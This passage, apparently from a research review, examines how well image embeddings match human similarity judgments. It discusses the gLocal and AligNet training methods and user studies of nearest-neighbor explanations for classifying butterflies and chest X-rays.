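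The gain is weaker evidence that people change how they weigh features. People chose images for their similarity to the query, and the models without context never receive the query. A fixed distance could also use the query, by rejecting whichever of the three images is farthest from it. Born and colleagues do not report this comparison, so some or all of the gain may come from having the query rather than from changing the weights. They also point out that two images can both resemble the query without resembling each other, although they built their triplets on the assumption that such images are similar. They removed triplets with two images from the same class, so the results are little evidence about choosing among neighbors that share a label.

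### Differences between people

People can still disagree about how similar two things are when they are told in what respect to compare them and what the alternatives are. *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used data from eight people who each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. DreamSim's similarities had an average correlation of only 0.245 with each person's arrangement.

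The researchers then adapted DreamSim to each person by weighting each of the 1,792 numbers in its embedding. They fitted the weights to a person's arrangement of 80 photographs and tested them on the other 20, repeating this with different splits. The correlation rose for all eight people, to an average of 0.314. Part of the gain may reflect preferences that all eight share but DreamSim lacks. However, people with more similar arrangements also ended up with more similar adapted metrics, which suggests that the weights capture real differences between individuals. A correlation of 0.314 still leaves most of each person's judgments unexplained.

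A metric can be described as personalized without being fitted to individuals. For *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) had 20 people try to recreate target pictures with an image generator and then rank their ten attempts by similarity to the target. Refitting a small set of LPIPS's weights to these rankings raised the correlation with them from 0.432 to 0.524. But the researchers fitted one set of weights for everyone, so CLPIPS is adapted to a task rather than to each person. They acknowledge that a single model can only capture its users' average preferences, and they did not directly test whether the new weights work for new images.

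Expertise changes which features people use to judge similarity. Medin and colleagues describe research in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features, while experts grouped them by underlying principles. Averaging the two groups' judgments would produce similarity scores that match neither group.

The choice of standard matters a great deal in radiology, where two reports can share most of their words but describe nodules of different sizes or in different lungs. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *QureRadEmbed*, trained an embedding for the text of radiology reports. The general-purpose model they started from picked the report with the better-matching size only 52.1% of the time, and the one with the correct side 66.1% of the time.

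To teach such distinctions, the researchers wrote down how much each attribute should count. Whether a finding is present and how large it is each have a weight of 2.5, severity has 1.2, the side of the body 1.0 and the certainty of the finding 0.6. The target similarity is mainly a weighted average of how well the attributes agree. For sizes a and b, agreement is

1 − 2|a − b| / max(a, b)

A 10 mm nodule and a 5 mm nodule therefore have a size agreement of 0. If the reports agree that a nodule is present and mention nothing else, their similarity is (2.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 0) / 5 = 0.5. If the nodules are the same size but the agreement on certainty is 0, the similarity is (2.5 + 2.5 + 0) / 5.6 = 0.89. Halving the size lowers the similarity far more than this difference in certainty does because the designers chose to give size more weight.

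After training, the embedding put reports in the intended order 99.6% of the time in artificial tests that changed one attribute at a time. It had learned the designers' rules, but radiologists may not judge reports the same way. On ReXVal, a set of reports that radiologists have rated, its rank correlation with their judgments was 0.336, compared with 0.445 for GREEN, a language model that looks for clinically important errors. GREEN took about 300 times as long, and Prabhu and colleagues present their embedding as a faster tool rather than a replacement for this kind of comparison.

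### What "more human-aligned" has to specify

Anyone who claims that an embedding is more human-aligned should state whose judgments it matches, in which respect, and among which alternatives. DreamSim's 96.2% on NIGHTS, for example, measures agreement with crowd workers judging overall similarity in clear-cut cases. A developer who reads only that figure would greatly overestimate how well DreamSim matches people's judgments of a named aspect, or the judgments of one particular person.

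For a program that explains a pneumonia diagnosis by showing similar X-rays, the doctors who will use it should judge similarity, based on the signs of pneumonia. The alternatives should be other X-rays the program could have shown, including ones that look similar but have a different diagnosis.

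## Which networks agree with people, and what changes when they are trained to?

Classification accuracy is a poor guide for a developer choosing an encoder whose nearest neighbors people will find similar. The training data and training objective matter more, and the developer can also train a network directly on human judgments.

### Accuracy, size and training data

Much of the early evidence comes from *Human alignment of neural network representations*, in which Muttenthaler and colleagues computed the zero-shot accuracy of many vision networks on THINGS. This accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with accuracy on ImageNet. As a check, the researchers built other triplets from the category labels of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The better ImageNet classifiers did score higher on these, so they were better at grouping pictures by category label, but their choices on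 THINGS were hardly closer to people's.

The researchers then compared networks that differed in one respect at a time. Agreement for ResNet-50, a common network design, varied considerably with its objective, the quantity that training minimizes. Different designs with the same objective reached similar levels of agreement, even though their ImageNet accuracy varied a lot. The number of weights made no visible difference.

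The training objective also affects agreement with people in networks that learn without labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 pull the embeddings of two altered copies of a photograph together and push the embeddings of other photographs away. Barlow Twins and VICReg, which do not push other photographs' embeddings away, classified ImageNet photographs better than SimCLR and MoCo-v2 but agreed less with human similarity judgments.

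Large and varied training data helped. After a linear probe, the best networks had been trained on image-text pairs or on a very large labeled collection. They matched 60% to 61.5% of human choices, where the noise ceiling is about 67%. But the image-text networks scored almost the same even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap. Networks trained on EcoSet, a photo collection designed to suit human vision, agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet.

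Agreement also varied by subject. The networks represented food and animals well, and sports equipment and royal objects poorly. Image-text networks were among the best overall, but before probing they were among the worst on triplets that people decided by whether something was a vehicle. A developer with a specialized collection should therefore test encoders on that collection instead of relying on a general ranking.

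The usual way of training a classifier helps explain why accuracy matters so little. The training penalty depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct label. If a network shown a picture of a duck gives "duck" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is the same whether the remaining 0.1 goes to "goose" or to "truck", so training doesn't directly reward the network for placing ducks nearer to geese than to trucks. In their later paper on gLocal, Muttenthaler and colleagues make the same point about tabby cats, which a classifier may place closer to raccoons than to other cats.

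### When better classifiers agree less

Some later results show agreement falling as networks improve at classification. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) tested vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. It measured their agreement with people on TID2013, a set of distorted pictures that people have rated for quality. Larger networks, longer training, stronger regularization and more heavily altered training images all lowered agreement, although these choices usually raise classification accuracy.

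The supplement to *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports comparable figures for object similarity. It compares three sizes of vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. The smallest matched 39.3% of human choices on THINGS, and the two larger ones matched about 35%, barely above chance. Three networks are too few to establish a rule about size, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found no trend with size across many designs. Neither result is a reason to expect more human-like neighbors from a larger classifier.

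The best layer also depends on the kind of similarity. On THINGS, later layers agreed with people more than earlier ones. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that agreement peaked in the final layer of every convolutional network it tested, but in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on images and text. A developer who uses the last layer by default may miss the layer that agrees most with people. But neighbors computed from a middle layer don't reflect what later layers do before the network makes its prediction.

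### Training on fewer categories

Training a network to separate a thousand classes may not make it arrange them as people would, and training it on fewer distinctions might work better. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* by replacing ImageNet's 1,000 labels with between 2 and 64 broad ones.

They derived the broad labels from the embeddings of an existing network, such as CLIP. They found the direction in which the embeddings of the ImageNet photographs vary most and split the photographs at the median. They then did the same along the direction with the next most variation, and so on. Photographs that fall on the same side of every split share a label, so three splits give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes.

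Mehta and Bonner trained new networks on these labels, keeping the design, images and training procedure the same. A simple network trained on eight classes agreed more with the THINGS judgments than the same network trained on 1,000, and more than CLIP, DINOv3 and every other existing network in the comparison. The improvement over 1,000 classes held for 82% of the individual concepts and for all ten broad groups, such as animals and vehicles. Training on coarse labels with only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the total, still produced more agreement than the full 1,000-class training.

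The researchers also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes agreed with people more than one trained on 1,000 classes, though slightly less than one trained on the CLIP-derived labels. None of these networks was trained on similarity judgments.

This is good evidence that broad distinctions account for much of the agreement on THINGS, but training on eight labels is not a reliable way to get better neighbor explanations. A duck and a goose will often share a label, and training then does not reward the network for distinguishing them. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that recognizing finer categories requires further learning. A bird-identification program that used the network with the highest score on THINGS could still retrieve the wrong species.

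### Do vision-language models do better?

Language describes many relations between objects that a photograph does not show, so models that process both text and images might agree with people more. The supplement to *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports a test of two Gemini models from 2025 on Levels, the dataset that separates coarse and fine similarity. The researchers showed each model three pictures and asked in words which was least similar to the others, so the test did not use embeddings.

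On triplets from broadly different categories, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the majority's answer 55.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.3%, compared with 57.4% for the best ordinary vision network. On triplets within a category, 2.0 Flash scored 58.8% and 2.5 Pro 61.3%. General language ability thus improved agreement modestly at best. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored below a specially trained metric when Wang and colleagues asked about named aspects of similarity.

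*Capability ≠ Interpretability* found in 2026 that vision networks generally agreed with people less on coarse similarity judgments than on fine ones. Coarse similarity is therefore the natural place to look for gains from training on human judgments.

### Correcting an embedding without scrambling its neighbors

The simplest way to train for agreement is to leave the network unchanged and apply a linear probe fitted to the THINGS answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues call the ordinary version of this probe the naive transform. It raises agreement on THINGS but can discard information that does not help predict those answers. For example, people can compare a dog, a chair and a banana without knowing the dog's breed, so the transform may shrink the embedding directions that distinguish breeds.

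Their gLocal transform adds a term that protects each image's neighborhood. For every ImageNet photograph i, it converts the cosines with all other photographs j into probabilities, so that the closest photographs get nearly all of the probability. It does this before the transformation (p) and after it (q), and penalizes differences through

L_local = −average of pᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ

Suppose a duck has a cosine of 0.9 with a goose, 0.8 with a swan and 0.2 with a truck. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.731, 0.269 and 0.001. If the transformation leaves the cosines unchanged, the duck's contribution to the penalty, summed over the three other pictures, is 0.587. If the goose and the swan swap cosines, it rises to 1.049. If the truck's cosine instead falls to −0.2, the sum rises only to 0.589. The transformation can therefore move distant categories around with little effect on the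 penalty, but changing which images are closest increases it much more.

The full objective is

(1 − α) L_human + α L_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

L_human is the usual penalty for mispredicting people's choices, and α sets how much the neighborhoods count. The last term keeps W close to a table that multiplies every number by the same constant c. Muttenthaler and colleagues report these results for a large CLIP network:

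| Test | Original | Naive transform | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Classification from five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

The two transforms agreed with human judgments on THINGS almost equally well, but the naive transform lowered classification accuracy by 20 points, while gLocal raised it by about 2. This fits the earlier finding that the naive transform changed the nearest neighbor of most photographs and gLocal changed it for about a quarter.

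An explanation based on neighbors fits the anomaly test better, because the test relies on distances to neighbors. A program stores the embeddings of one class, such as cats, and flags a new image as foreign if its embedding is far from the five nearest stored ones. The score is the chance that a foreign image is farther from its nearest stored neighbors than a real member of the class is, so guessing gives 50%. Even the naive transform improved this score for the network in the table, probably because broad distinctions are often enough to tell one class from all the others. Identifying the right class among many similar ones requires the finer information that the transform had damaged.

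The gains from gLocal were also largest for broad categories. With the same CLIP network, accuracy rose by 6.6 points on a task with 13 very broad classes but by only 0.4 points on a texture task. For a CLIP network trained on two billion image-text pairs, accuracy fell slightly on textures and on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Networks trained only on ImageNet gained little outside the broadest categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks' embeddings lack some of the concepts people use, which a linear transformation cannot add.

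A control experiment suggests that the gains came from the human answers themselves. The researchers fitted gLocal to the triplets after replacing each person's choice with a different object. The resulting transformation either changed nothing or made the embedding considerably worse for other tasks.

### AligNet: from human answers to millions of labels

The AligNet method changes the network itself instead of correcting its output. This requires many more images than THINGS offers. When the researchers trained networks directly on the THINGS answers, the networks fitted those 1,854 photographs too closely and, in almost all cases, became worse at classifying ImageNet. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes how the team used THINGS to produce artificial judgments about other pictures.

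The researchers began with a teacher, a large version of SigLIP, and fitted a linear transformation of its embeddings to the probabilities of people's answers on THINGS triplets. If people would probably split 60-30-10 over a triplet, the teacher should reproduce that split instead of putting all its weight on one answer. Most THINGS triplets have only one recorded answer, so they estimated the probabilities with VICE. The transformation raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.

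Next, the researchers ran ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs through the teacher and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar embeddings. They made ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, to avoid having many triplets of three unrelated things. They then used the teacher's similarities to assign a probability to each of the three possible pairs in a triplet.

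Finally, they trained other networks, called students, to reproduce these probabilities. This step is known as distillation. If the teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, training minimizes

Σ p log(p / q)

Suppose the teacher gives the three pairs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The loss is 0.19, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so training does not push the student to be more certain than the teacher. A second term penalizes changes to the student's original weights, to preserve what the student had already learned.

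Changing the whole network helps most when its embedding lacks the information that people use to judge similarity. For a medium-sized ImageNet classifier, a linear transformation of the embedding raised accuracy on THINGS from 34.9% to 45.5%, while AligNet, which changes the whole network, raised it to 60.5%. For a SigLIP student, the linear transformation alone raised accuracy from 43.2% to 61.5%, and AligNet added only one more point. The SigLIP embedding apparently contained most of that information already and needed only a different weighting.

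### Coarse, fine and class-boundary triplets

To measure what had changed, the team collected Levels, a dataset in which 473 people picked the odd one out from sets of three ImageNet photographs. Coarse triplets show three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a network's answer counts as correct if it matches the majority's choice.

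The table gives averages over seven students, calculated from the individual scores in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. In the third column, the students copied a teacher that had not been fitted to human answers.

| Triplets | Before training | Copying an unfitted teacher | AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 61.9% |
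| Fine | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Class-boundary | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

The score on coarse triplets rose by 23 points, compared with 9 on fine triplets and 7 on class-boundary triplets. The third column shows how much of each gain came from the human answers rather than from copying a strong network. Fitting the teacher to people added about 13 points on coarse triplets but only 3 on fine ones. About two thirds of the improvement on fine triplets therefore came from copying SigLIP.

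The gains varied widely between students. The largest ImageNet classifier nearly doubled its coarse score, from 35.5% to 68.6%, while DINO, which started with the best fine score (62.9%), did not improve on fine triplets. After training, all seven students had similar scores, so the choice of starting network mattered much less.

Any rise in fine scores is surprising, because the teacher had no human judgments about pictures of the same category. The researchers suggest that combining the human answers about broad categories with the teacher's fine distinctions produced a better arrangement overall. On ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected within single categories, agreement rose clearly for animals and automobiles, but the versions of the training hardly differed for fruits, furniture and vegetables. The researchers point out that animals and automobiles are better represented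 in THINGS.

On coarse and class-boundary triplets, AligNet students scored above the agreement among people because their score compares them with the majority's answer, while the human figure compares each of the five people with the majority of the other four.

Suppose four of the five people choose the duck as the odd one out and one chooses the goose. Each of the four matches the majority of the others, but the fifth does not, so human agreement is 80%. A network that picks the duck scores 100%. The gap is larger with a three-to-two vote. If we leave out one of the three, the other four are tied, and if we leave out one of the two, that person disagrees with the majority. Human agreement is at most 60%, even if every tie counts as a match, while a network that picks the most popular answer still scores 100%.

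On fine triplets, which test judgments of pictures in the same category, the students averaged 60.7%, five points below the agreement among people. The same scoring favors the networks here, so their real shortfall is probably larger.

### Are networks uncertain about the same triplets as people?

Since the teacher learned from probabilities, its students might also learn which choices people find difficult. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* tests this with response times, on the assumption that people take longer when they are less certain. The median response time was 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.1 for fine and 3.3 for coarse.

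The researchers measured a network's uncertainty by the entropy, −Σ p log p, of its probabilities for the three possible pairs. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10.

Before training, the correlation between entropy and response time on coarse triplets was at most 0.18 for any network. After AligNet, it was between 0.48 and 0.51, so the networks' uncertainty became a useful but far from perfect sign of which triplets people find hard. Response time is also a rough measure of human uncertainty, since its correlation with how much people disagreed about a triplet was only between 0.33 and 0.44.

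A neighbor explanation could usefully show this kind of uncertainty. If the two nearest training images are about equally similar to the query, a program could display both instead of presenting one as the obvious match. However, the entropy doesn't measure whether the predicted label is correct, since a query can have an obvious match whose label is wrong for it.

### Learning from one example and recognizing unfamiliar images

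Human-aligned embeddings also helped with some ordinary classification tasks. In one-shot classification, a program learns each class from a single labeled picture. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. One of the largest gains was on a collection of pet breeds, where DINOv2's accuracy became 2.7 times as high.

Students that copied a teacher not fitted to human similarity judgments still made most of the gain in one-shot accuracy. Fitting the teacher to those judgments added a small but statistically significant amount. The researchers attribute the improvement largely to the teacher and the distillation method.

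Some of the clearest benefits again involve broad categories. The BREEDS tests train a classifier on some members of a category and test it on others. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognize poodles. AligNet improved every network on these tests. One network trained only on the AligNet triplets did almost as well as the others on two of the four tests. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. Training on the triplets alone worked well for broad categories but could not replace ordinary training for finer distinctions.

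AligNet also improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify, by 5.6 points on average and by up to 9.5. The benefit was less reliable for strong encoders. SigLIP students became slightly worse at recognizing corrupted pictures and artistic renditions. On robustness tests like these, AligNet had little effect on the newer SigLIP 2 or made it worse. A developer who starts with a recent encoder therefore can't count on the gains that AligNet brought to older classifiers.

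### Training on finer judgments

People compared pictures of the same kind of thing for NIGHTS, DreamSim's training data, so it covers a different level of similarity. Sundaram and colleagues (2024) tested how this sort of training affects other tasks. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), they found that the tuned networks were better than the originals at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object, and dividing a picture into its parts.

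Finding the same object again is similar to a neighbor search, so this is encouraging for neighbor explanations. Counting and segmentation depend on a picture's layout, which people probably also used when comparing the pictures in NIGHTS.

Training that improves agreement at one level can reduce it at another. Fu and colleagues found that tuning on NIGHTS lowered agreement with THINGS. Training in the other direction seems less harmful. On BAPPS, where people compare distorted patches, AligNet changed the scores only slightly and raised them more often than it lowered them. DINO was an exception, becoming worse at judging deliberate distortions but better at judging the output of real software. The small changes are unsurprising, because the comparison used early layers and AligNet's training targets the final embedding.

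### What happens to the neighbors?

AligNet consistently moves pictures from the same everyday category, such as dogs, closer together. It moves pictures from the same broad group, such as animals, somewhat closer and pictures from different groups apart. Before this training, one ImageNet classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, color or background. Afterward, it placed them closer to other animals.

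A person would probably find the new neighbors more sensible. When people judged cases where an AligNet student and a student of the unfitted teacher disagreed, every participant agreed with the AligNet student more often. The other student relied more on superficial features of style.

How much training on human judgments changes an explanation depends on the collection. A lizard in a small and varied set of photographs may have no close match, so an encoder that confuses lizards with leaves could return a leaf as the nearest neighbor. AligNet would correct that kind of mistake. In a collection with a thousand lizards, the nearest neighbor is probably a lizard already, and which lizard it is depends on species, pose and background. Training on human judgments has brought much smaller gains on those distinctions.

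The benefit is even smaller if a program searches only among training images with the predicted label. It will then never show a leaf for a picture it has labeled "lizard", so moving lizards away from leaves has no effect on the explanation, although it may improve the prediction. Only changes in how the lizard images are ranked can affect which one the user sees.

The pneumonia program is an extreme case because all of its images are chest X-rays, which belong to a single broad category. Better coarse similarity would not help to choose among them. A developer could use AligNet to score much higher on THINGS and still have no evidence that the neighbors of any X-ray had improved.

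## Does human-aligned similarity help people decide and understand?

A higher score on a similarity benchmark matters to a doctor only if the embedding's neighbors help the doctor reach the right diagnosis. Researchers can test this by comparing how accurately people classify new cases when shown neighbors from an ordinary embedding or a human-aligned one. Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, using chest X-rays and pictures of butterflies and moths.

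### One embedding for two tasks

A network trained only on similarity judgments can find convincing neighbors, but they would not come from the embedding that the classifier uses. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one network to classify images and to match people's 2AFC choices. For one labeled image and one triplet, the loss is

λ · [−log p(correct label)] + (1 − λ) · max(0, d(r, chosen) − d(r, rejected) + 1)

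Here r is the reference image and d is the Euclidean distance between embeddings. At λ = 1 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at λ = 0 it learns only from similarity judgments. The main experiments use λ = 0.5.

The second term works like DreamSim's loss, but requires a gap of 1 between the two distances. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, for a classification loss of 0.105. If the rejected image is only 0.4 farther from the reference than the chosen one, the similarity loss is 0.6. The total loss is then 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.353, most of which comes from the similarity judgment.

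Crowd workers supplied 4,000 choices for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. In about 16% of the insect triplets and 21% of the X-ray triplets, the worker contradicted the labels by judging an image from the wrong class to be closer. Liu and colleagues also trained models without these choices and used one of them in the butterfly experiment, so the embedding in that experiment reflects human similarity judgments only where they agree with the labels.

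Learning both tasks reduced accuracy little or not at all. The filtered network classified 97.5% of the butterflies and moths correctly, the same as the ordinary network. On X-rays, the jointly trained versions scored between 95.4% and 97.1%, compared with 97.3% for the ordinary network.

### Neutral and persuasive support

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the examples. Neutral support shows the nearest training image from each class, such as the most similar pneumonia X-ray and the most similar normal one. Persuasive support shows the nearest image from the class the model predicts and the farthest image from the other class. This makes the predicted class look like the obvious match, so they advise against using it in practice and include it only as another test of the embeddings. As a baseline, they showed some people one random image from each class.

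Thirty people in each condition classified the insects, and about 50 in each condition classified the X-rays, with these examples beside them:

| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary embedding, neutral | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Human-aligned embedding, neutral | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Ordinary embedding, persuasive | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Human-aligned embedding, persuasive | 97.8% | 90.0% |

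With neutral support, accuracy was higher with human-aligned neighbors than with ordinary ones by 34.8 points for the insects and 15.3 points for the X-rays. Part of the insect gap arises because people classified insects less accurately with ordinary neighbors than with random examples. For X-rays, ordinary neighbors and random examples gave about the same accuracy. Compared with random examples, human-aligned neighbors raised accuracy by 17.8 points for the insects and 13.2 points for the X-rays.

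Nobody classified the images without examples, so the experiment cannot show how much any of the examples helped. This matters most for the butterflies, which many people can tell from moths without help.

### Which neighbor made the difference?

Liu and colleagues tested whether this result arose because the human-aligned embedding found a better match from the correct class. They showed people a test image with the same-class neighbor from each embedding and asked which neighbor looked closer. People preferred the human-aligned neighbor only 53.2% of the time for insects and 51.6% for X-rays, and the X-ray figure was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

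By a rough calculation, this fits the accuracy results badly. Each insect class contained two species, so a random example from the correct class would show the test image's own species about half the time. If people always answered correctly when shown the right species and guessed otherwise, they would score 75%, close to the 77.5% they achieved with random examples. By the same reasoning, the 95.3% accuracy with human-aligned neighbors implies that those neighbors were the right species about 91% of the time, while the 60.5% accuracy with ordinary neighbors implies only 21%. At those rates, people should have preferred the human-aligned neighbor in about 85% of the direct comparisons.

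So the neighbor from the wrong class must matter too. When the prediction is correct, neutral and persuasive support show the same image from the correct class and differ only in the image from the wrong class. For the ordinary embedding, replacing the nearest wrong-class insect with the farthest one raised accuracy from 60.5% to 79.5%. If the human-aligned embedding's wrong-class neighbors looked less like the test image than the ordinary embedding's did, that difference could explain much of the human-aligned embedding's advantage.

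The available evidence comes from a simulation and suggests the opposite. Liu and colleagues simulated a person with a network trained only on the similarity judgments, which matched about 76% of people's choices on new triplets. In 97.5% of cases, the network placed the wrong-class neighbor from the human-aligned embedding closer to the test image than the one from the ordinary embedding, which should make the task harder. The network also classified 87.5% of the insects correctly with either embedding, whereas real people did far better with the human-aligned one.

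People may do more than pick the image that looks most similar overall. If the wrong-class neighbor has the same pose and background as the test image, the remaining differences, such as wing shape, may be easier to notice. Liu and colleagues suggest that neutral support lets people examine such small differences, but they did not test whether this caused the gain. Researchers could test this by pairing the same-class neighbor from one embedding with the wrong-class neighbor from the other.

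The X-ray result is also hard to explain because the joint training may have hardly increased agreement with human judgments. According to the paper's table, the ordinary embeddings matched 57.1% and 58.8% of people's similarity choices on new triplets, and the jointly trained ones matched between 56.1% and 60.2%. The text contradicts the table, giving 72.2% for the best jointly trained embeddings. If the table is right, closer agreement is a doubtful explanation for the 15-point gain in accuracy.

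### When people look at the wrong features

Liu and colleagues simulated what happens when human similarity is a poor guide to the label, using the two invented insect species, which can be told apart only by head and body size. They varied how much weight a simulated person gave to each feature, generated 40,000 triplets from each set of weights, and trained embeddings on the triplets.

The first column below shows how often the insect that looks most similar to the simulated person has the correct label. The others show the person's accuracy with neutral support:

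| Most similar insect has the right label | Ordinary embedding | Joint training, all judgments | Joint training, conflicting judgments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.3% | 60.3% | 75.9% |
| 83% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 92.8% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

Training on all the human judgments gave higher accuracy than the ordinary embedding only when similarity always agreed with the label. In the other rows, it lowered accuracy by up to 15 points. Removing the judgments that conflicted with the labels made accuracy at least as high as with the ordinary embedding in every row, but a developer needs correct labels to know which judgments to remove. Human judgments therefore helped when they drew attention to features that also determine the label.

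The filtered judgments might therefore help only because they contain hidden information about the labels. Liu and colleagues checked this by training on two other kinds of triplets in the 92% setting. Triplets made from the labels alone gave an accuracy of 72.3%. Triplets in which both candidates came from the same class, so that the choice could not reveal a label, gave 96.0%. In this simulation, the benefit came from the similarity judgments. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the check with real people.

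The first row describes a person who ignores head and body size and judges only by tail and texture. With the filtered embedding, this person scored 75.9% with neutral support, about the same as with the ordinary embedding. With persuasive support, the score was 100%.

The person achieved this without using any feature that determines the species. The program showed one insect from the predicted class whose tail and texture matched those of the insect being labeled, and one from the other class whose tail and texture did not. The person chose the better match and so always gave the predicted label, which was correct because the classifier made no errors. If the classifier had mislabeled an insect, the same method would have led the person to the wrong answer.

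Persuasive support also worked well when Liu and colleagues trained the embedding on very few similarity judgments, but accuracy with neutral support fell as they used fewer judgments. High accuracy with persuasive support is therefore weak evidence that an embedding closely matches human similarity, and no evidence that the person understands the task.

### Deciding without seeing a prediction

Liu and colleagues did not show people the model's predictions, so that they would concentrate on the images. The experiments therefore measure how well people use examples to make their own decisions. A neighbor explanation, by contrast, appears beside a prediction and is meant to help a person decide whether to accept it.

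Wrong predictions were also rare. The butterfly test set had 40 images, so an accuracy of 97.5% means one error. The X-ray test set had about 630 images, of which the ordinary classifier mislabeled about 17. Even if people had seen the predictions, there would have been few errors with which to test whether the neighbors help people catch mistakes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also warns that high-quality examples can deceive people.

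With neutral human-aligned neighbors, people classified 79.1% of X-rays correctly, while the ordinary classifier alone got 97.3% right. Someone who copied the classifier's answers would therefore have done better than the average participant. Neighbors would be more useful if they helped people recognize the classifier's few errors without rejecting many of its correct answers.

The participants were laypeople who received brief instructions about chest X-rays. The median participant finished the whole butterfly task in under four minutes, or about six seconds per image. Liu and colleagues expect human-aligned neighbors to help doctors too, but a radiologist already knows what pneumonia looks like and may gain less from a similar case.

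We also can't conclude much from the experiments about whether people learned anything, because participants had examples beside every image and never took a test without them. Some may have learned how an X-ray showing pneumonia differs from a normal one, while others may just have matched shades of gray.

### Other tests with people

No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments. *Towards Effective Case-Based Decision Support with Human-Compatible Representations* is an earlier workshop version of the same work, and Liu's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans with Machines* (2024), presents the same butterfly and X-ray studies, so the three publications should count as one piece of evidence.

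The closest thing to a second test is a study of teaching. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) had a program teach categories to 480 people. The program received a grid of items with their categories, chose the item closest to the center of each category, and revealed that item's label. The learner saw the same items and labeled the rest. In some conditions, the researchers shuffled the program's grid so that its layout differed from the learner's.

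If the layouts match, each revealed item lies in the middle of its category, where it is a good guide to its surroundings. If they do not, it may lie anywhere in the learner's grid, even next to items from another category. Learners were generally more accurate when the layouts were more alike. When the categories were columns of the grid, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.86 for drawings of dinosaurs and 0.59 for blank cells. Each correlation was calculated from only six levels of alignment, and only the one for dinosaurs was statistically significant.

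Sucholutsky and colleagues also estimated that learners would be about as accurate with a poorly aligned teacher (alignment 0.3) that made no errors as with a well-aligned one (alignment 0.8) that mislabeled 40% of items. They calculated this after the experiment by changing the labels, so learners never had a teacher that made mistakes.

Because the researchers set the alignment themselves, this experiment gives better causal evidence than a comparison of existing networks. But the task made a benefit likely, because a blank cell has no feature except its position, and a learner whose grid differs from the teacher's has no other information to use. Some learners ignored the nearest example and filled the grid with tile-like patterns, so nearest-neighbor methods do not always describe how people use examples.

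Studies with doctors don't settle whether alignment helps, but they give some idea of how useful neighbors from an ordinary embedding are. In *Dissimilar Similarities*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) asked two radiologists and two orthopedic surgeons to assess 18 difficult spine X-rays. With each X-ray, the doctors saw four cases retrieved using an ordinary classifier's embedding. They rated each case from 1 to 4 for similarity to the X-ray and for usefulness in interpreting it.

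The cosine similarities correlated at 0.41 with the experts' median similarity ratings, while the experts correlated at 0.64 with one another. The average usefulness rating was 2 ("poorly useful"). This fits the finding that ordinary X-ray neighbors helped laypeople no more than random examples. However, the program had selected all of these cases for their closeness, which narrows the range of similarities and may lower the correlation. Cabitza and colleagues did not test a human-aligned embedding or measure whether the cases changed the experts' diagnoses.

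Retrieved cases can help doctors under some conditions. AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which doctors diagnosed lung disease from CT scans before and after using an image search engine. Their accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%, and they agreed with one another more often. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the scans a second time. The study also did not compare search engines that differed in how closely their similarity measures matched doctors' judgments.

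Researchers have long been able to run such a comparison. Muramatsu's *Overview on subjective similarity of images for content-based medical image retrieval* describes networks trained on similarity ratings of breast lesions. In tests on new cases, more than 80% of the images the networks retrieved had the same classification as the query, benign or malignant. This is a good retrieval result, but it does not show whether doctors made better decisions with the images.

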